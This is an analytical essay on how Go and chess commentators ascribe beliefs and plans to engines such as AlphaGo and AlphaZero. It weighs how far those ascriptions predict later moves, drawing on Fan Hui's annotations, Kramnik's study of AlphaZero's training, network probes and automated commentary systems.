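Go players found it easy to say what KataGo believed about its ring of stones, but only after they had seen it lose. Similarly, commentators usually say what an engine, as players call a strong program, must have thought or wanted only after it makes a surprising move. Their explanation may help predict the engine's later moves, or it may fit only the move it was meant to explain.

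### From a surprising move to a belief

Dennett's predictor starts with beliefs and goals and works out the move. Commentators mostly work in the other direction:

1. List the moves a strong player would consider.
2. Compare the list with the move the program played, and note any surprise.
3. Ask what aim or belief would make the move sensible.
4. Predict how play should continue if the program has that aim or belief.
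5. Check the prediction against the game, or against continuations the program itself examined.

Fan Hui, a professional who had played AlphaGo in 2015, comes close to this procedure in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, where he annotates a game that DeepMind's Go program played against itself. Two world champions, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, helped him with the analysis. At move 34 they expected White to extend a line of two stones, because otherwise Black could bend around the front of the line, which players learn to treat as urgent. White invaded elsewhere instead.

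Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had failed to understand how important that point was. But when the three players tried the bend on a board, Black gained less from it than they had expected. AlphaGo might instead have believed that the point wasn't urgent in this position, which would also explain the move. If so, Black should have been in no hurry to take the point either, and Black did play elsewhere. After move 48, Fan concluded that neither side had ever been concerned about it. Zhou still said he would have extended, but he was disagreeing with AlphaGo's belief, not with the claim that AlphaGo held it.

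### Move 37

The most famous surprise came on 10 March 2016, in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. After Lee placed a white stone on the right side, AlphaGo replied unusually far from the edge with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written during the match, reports that Michael Redmond, a professional commentating live in English, took the move for a transmission error. According to the post, the "more normal move" he had in mind would have supported Black's stones in the lower right. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his answer.

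Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that a DeepMind programmer had looked up the move and found that AlphaGo gave it a probability of about one in ten thousand. At that probability, recording the move takes log₂(10,000) = 13.3 bits. Recording it with no theory, by treating each of the 325 or so empty points as equally likely, takes only 8.3 bits, so AlphaGo's first guess predicted the move less well than having no theory. Redmond said that AlphaGo could "think itself out of" its pattern-matching, and admitted that he didn't understand the mechanics. The search does this when it rates a move more highly than the policy's low probability would suggest.

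Commentators attributed different aims to AlphaGo's move 37, a shoulder hit. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes a first impression that it was a beginner's move, since it let White firm up the right side, but adds that it had influence towards the centre and the top. *AlphaGo Don’t Care* (Kierulf, 2016) explains the shoulder hit as making sense of two earlier black moves, 15 and 29. The move fits both accounts. Lee's reply at the top instead of on the right suggests that he thought the top was under pressure, but this is evidence about his beliefs, not AlphaGo's.

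According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the later program KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This confirms that the move was sensible, but we can't tell from either program's choice which of the proposed aims is right.

Lee later said that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind. Silver and colleagues quote him as saying, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." It is hard to predict AlphaGo's play from this remark, because Lee doesn't say what a creative player will do next. Kierulf's joke that "AlphaGo don't care" is more useful because it comes with examples of preparatory moves that professionals always make and AlphaGo skipped, so a reader can predict that AlphaGo will skip others.

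Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, agrees with Dennett that someone in Lee's position has to predict the program's moves by treating it as a rational opponent. But Bridewell warns that people who say AlphaGo "discovered" or "understood" something often use these words so loosely that they hide how little has been explained.

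### One annotated move

Later in the self-play game, Black jumped between two groups of white stones, one in the centre and one on the right, with move 133. AlphaGo then gave Black a 53 per cent chance of winning. White's move 136 seemed to give away points, but within a few moves AlphaGo's estimate had swung to 65 per cent for White. Fan's comments on this passage contain several kinds of ascription:

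| Fan's comment | Kind | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Black "believes that White will be overwhelmed" | Belief | Weak, since AlphaGo gave Black only 53 per cent |
| Black thinks that both white groups could die | Belief | Would need lines from AlphaGo in which they die |
| Black plays 133 to split the groups | Goal | Would need similar positions in which one group is safe and Black doesn't split them |
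| White also believes that the situation is difficult | Belief | AlphaGo's estimate, which left White 47 per cent |
| It is "as though both sides failed to foresee" 136 | Absence of a belief | The estimate began to shift when White played it |
| If Black cuts through, White will cut in return and win narrowly | Plan | AlphaGo's own predicted line of 69 moves |
| White plays 136 to help connect its stones if Black cuts | Plan | Analysis by Fan, Gu and Zhou |
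| A losing move by Black at 153 reflects "desperation" | Figure of speech | AlphaGo was far behind |

Fan's statement that Black expects to overwhelm White is much stronger than AlphaGo's estimate justifies. "Black slightly prefers its position" would be closer. A plainer version of the remark about desperation is that if AlphaGo's only goal is to win, it has no more reason to save points when it is losing than it did when it played slack moves while winning.

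The explanation of move 136 changed while the three players studied it. After several hours they decided that the move would help White connect its groups if Black cut. Then Zhou found a way for Black to stop the connection and capture three white stones, and they concluded that White would profit even if those stones died. Their analysis may well be good, but the move looked sensible to them both before and after Zhou's discovery, for different reasons. If AlphaGo had a particular reason for playing it, at least one of their explanations was wrong or incomplete.

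Black didn't cut in the game, so neither the 69-move line nor the players' own variations occurred. White soon connected the whole centre by another route, which supports the general claim that White wanted to connect, but not the detailed plan.

"Plan" may also be too strong a word for a line that AlphaGo predicts. Bridewell, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, treats an intention as a commitment. A person who intends to go to the bakery stores the result of an earlier decision and arranges other plans around it. AlphaGo searches again at every move and drops a line as soon as another looks better. It can also mispredict its opponent's moves, even when the opponent is a copy of itself. Earlier in the game, Fan writes that Black "thinks" White will cut in the centre, but White starts a slower attack instead. This example assumes that Fan took the line from AlphaGo's own search.

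### AlphaZero's style

A commentator can predict more from a preference that lasts for many games than from a single move. In *Game Changer* (2019), grandmaster Matthew Sadler and women's international master Natasha Regan describe such preferences in AlphaZero's chess. They studied more than two thousand games, most of them unpublished at the time, and had access to AlphaZero's evaluations and its developers.

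They claim, for example, that AlphaZero often advances a rook's pawn, which starts on the edge of the board, and places it near the enemy king. They also say that it likes positions in which the players' remaining bishops stand on opposite colours, and that it gives up pieces for time, space or lasting damage to the opponent's position. Sadler told DeepMind that AlphaZero played with a "very human sense of consistent purpose" from its first move, while traditional engines could drift when there was nothing concrete to calculate.

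Keene (2019), in *Game changer*, a review of the book, singles out its conclusion that AlphaZero plays like Garry Kasparov, attacking, sacrificing and seeking the initiative while keeping its own king safe. The comparison conveys many preferences in very few words to someone who knows Kasparov's games. Whether it saves bits depends on how far the likeness extends beyond the games that inspired it.

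The claim about rook's pawns is easier to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong player in AlphaZero's positions would plant a rook's pawn near the enemy king in 20 per cent of games, while AlphaZero does so in 40 per cent. Someone who knows about the preference saves, on average,

$$0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.15 \text{ bits}$$

a game when recording whether it happens. Over the 210 chess games against Stockfish that DeepMind released, that comes to about 32 bits. Picking this preference from a menu of a thousand takes ten bits, so stating it would be worthwhile.

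Sadler and Regan drew hypotheses about AlphaZero's style and evaluations from its design and then checked them against its games with Stockfish, which is better than explaining each game separately. But if they already knew the games when they chose the hypotheses, agreement with those games is weaker evidence than agreement with new ones. A collection of AlphaZero's most striking wins would also make its sacrifices seem more common than they are. Sadler and Regan could avoid this because DeepMind's staff ran test games and test positions for them.

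### A grandmaster's account of AlphaZero's training

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, described AlphaZero at successive stages of training for a 2021 paper with McGrath and colleagues. His coauthors had pairs of these versions play each other and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing their measurements.

Kramnik thought that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth and lost material in complicated exchanges. The version from step 32,000 valued material well but overestimated its own attacks and underestimated its opponent's long-term sacrifices. By step 128,000, the program had a much better sense of which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted a piece that the 64,000-step version had sacrificed, then defended well and won with the extra material.

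These descriptions ascribe false beliefs to players with known weaknesses, which Dennett's procedure does only in its last step. They agree with the statistical finding that material mattered to AlphaZero's value estimate early in training and king safety mattered later. They also imply predictions. For example, if the 32,000-step version overestimates its attacks, its value estimates while attacking should be higher than its results justify.

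Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to learn tactics before positional play, which depends on slower, longer-term advantages. To test this, he chose ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones, all considered equal for both players. Each pair of versions then played 100 games from every opening, with these results for the later version:

| Versions | Openings | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
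| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| 64,000 steps against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 12.5% | 33.8% |
| 128,000 steps against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 3.8% | 58.4% |

In the first pair, the later version's advantage on chess's Elo rating scale was 365 points in tactical openings and 343 in positional ones. In the second pair, it was 152 points in tactical openings and 123 in positional ones. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence that AlphaZero learned tactics earlier or faster.

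The evidence seems weaker than that, and although Kramnik may be right, these games don't show it. If tactics came first, the tactical lead should shrink or reverse in the second pair as positional skill catches up, but it grew slightly. Quiet openings also produce more draws, which reduce the rating gap whatever the players have learned. In decisive games, the later version did better in the quiet openings. In the first pair, it won about 64 games for each loss in quiet openings, compared with 20 in tactical ones, and in the second pair it won about 10, compared with 4.

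Still, his remark led to an experiment on new games that could have gone against him, which commentary rarely does.

### Prediction and rationalisation

In the first game of the 2016 match, AlphaGo's move 102 clearly surprised Lee. Redmond said he had expected a move like it because White needed one. He suggested that Lee had missed it because he wasn't treating AlphaGo like a top human player. If so, Redmond predicted better because he credited AlphaGo with more rationality than Lee did. But he said this two days later, so hindsight may have affected his memory of what he expected.

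By the fifth game, people had learned that a move that surprised them might not be a mistake. Redmond said that AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to one in the fourth game, which Lee had won. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) said that an early move that looked like a mistake could have been "a creative and effective new move", which was a reasonable possibility to consider after move 37. But a commentator who can call any odd move a blunder or a stroke of genius, depending on the result, has predicted nothing. Ascribing beliefs and plans to AlphaGo in this way is no more useful for prediction than ascribing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the world.

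In a milder case from Fan's notes, Gu and Zhou called the self-play game "totally one-sided" in White's favour at about move 83, but AlphaGo put White's chance of winning at 51.5 per cent. Fan then explained why the game was close, pointing out that Black had a fair amount of territory and that White's corner wasn't completely safe. His reasons are plausible, but he gave them after he knew AlphaGo's estimate. If AlphaGo had given White 80 per cent, he could have pointed to White's potential in the centre.

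Redmond and Lee also disagreed about who was ahead in the game with move 37. Redmond thought Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, while Lee said after losing that he had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). It is hard to say which of them was right. A claim about what AlphaGo thought of the position is easier to check, because DeepMind could look up its numerical estimate.

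In a fair test of commentary, commentators would write down their ascriptions before seeing the games used to score them. They would convert each ascription into probabilities for moves, for features of play such as a queen exchange, or for the program's own estimates. The experimenter would then count the bits these forecasts saved across all the ascriptions, including failed ones that people might have forgotten.

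The commentator's forecast should be compared with one from an equally strong player, or another engine, that has no information about this program's preferences. This would separate the effect of the ascription from the commentator's skill at finding good moves. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts came close to such a test when they tried to find its moves in new positions, though nobody asked them to say what it believed.

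Some test positions should also be ones where rival ascriptions lead to different predictions. If one commentator says that AlphaZero pushes its rook's pawn to attack the king and another says that it just likes space, both should forecast its moves in positions where the push gains space on the side of the board away from the king.

### What Go comments reveal about networks

Researchers have also used commentary as data. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 annotated Go games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

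The researchers picked the 30 most common Go terms in the comments, and 60 ordinary words as controls. They fed the positions into two networks. One had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement learning, like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. For each word, they trained linear probes to predict whether the comment on a position contained it, based on the activity in a layer of the network.

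A probe's score was how often it ranked a random position whose comment used the word above a random position whose comment didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
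| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Probes predicted Go terms significantly better than ordinary words, and did better on the trained imitation network than on an untrained copy. The two networks' scores were also highly correlated across words (0.97). Information about the terms was usually easiest to read from the later layers. Simple patterns that Tomlin and colleagues defined by rules, such as a wall of four stones in a row, were easiest to read from the early layers.

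This suggests that some of the terms people use for Go match distinctions also found in a network, even one that learned by reinforcement. But the probes predict what a reviewer would mention, and reviewers leave out obvious threats and discuss moves that nobody played. This helps explain why the Go terms averaged only about 0.7, compared with more than 0.95 for the rule-based patterns. The ordinary word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, presumably because reviewers tend to use it when discussing certain kinds of position. As with other probes, a good score doesn't show that a network has the concept or uses it to choose moves.

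The comments are also about games played by people. A reviewer who writes that White should be solid "if white wants to defend" is ascribing a possible goal to a human player, not to the network. To study how commentators ascribe aims to a program, researchers could collect comments on the program's own games, label each aim ascribed to it, and see which aims predicted its later moves.

### Commentary written by machines

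Programs can now write the commentary too. In *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) trained a chess engine together with models that wrote comments in five categories, including a move's quality and the planning behind it. They wanted the models to imitate how a commentator thinks, using the engine's predictions and its representation of the board. The system outperformed earlier ones in every category. Because its training examples were comments by people, it learned to write what a person would say about a move, even where it drew on the engine.

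In later work, it is easier to see what the engine does and what the writer does. For *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022), Lee, Wu and colleagues collected 373,919 comments that players had written about their own games on a web forum. They trained a language model to write a comment from the position, the move and tags that other models had assigned to the comment. The tags recorded details such as whether the player called the move good or a blunder and which alternative the player suggested.

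To comment on a new game, Lee and colleagues took the tags for move quality and better alternatives from Leela Chess Zero. They graded each move by the difference between Leela's estimated chance of winning after that move and its estimate after the best move. The language model generated the rest of the comment based on what people tend to write in such cases.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, the system correctly treated a move as good but explained, falsely, that White couldn't move a rook on the open file. A reader might take this for Leela's reason, though Leela's output included no reason. Lee and colleagues also left out comments about the rationale for a move, where a commentator would normally describe plans, and concentrated on describing, grading and comparing moves. A larger language model would probably make fewer mistakes about the board, but if it received only these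 tags, it would still have to invent Leela's reasons.

Lee and colleagues evaluated the system by asking crowdworkers which of two commentaries they preferred. The workers first had to solve some checkmate puzzles. For each comparison, three workers judged each of 100 short sequences from games. They preferred the new system to a 2018 one at least 72 per cent of the time. But they preferred its descriptions of moves to those of a language model that had no access to the board in only 55 per cent of sequences. Random choices would produce a result at least that good nearly one time in five.

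Preference is therefore a poor measure of accuracy, at least for descriptions of moves. Crowdworkers also sometimes rejected assessments that were correct by Leela's standard. Lee and colleagues doubt that human judgement will be enough to evaluate commentary based on engines stronger than any person. To test how well their full system tracked the pieces, they had it complete phrases such as "White's bishop on", and it named a correct square only 73 per cent of the time.

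Workers could instead read the commentary and then predict Leela's choices in later positions. If the commentary gives Leela's actual reasons, they should predict better than workers who saw only the moves. A well-written comment with an invented reason might make their predictions worse, even if it won a vote on style.
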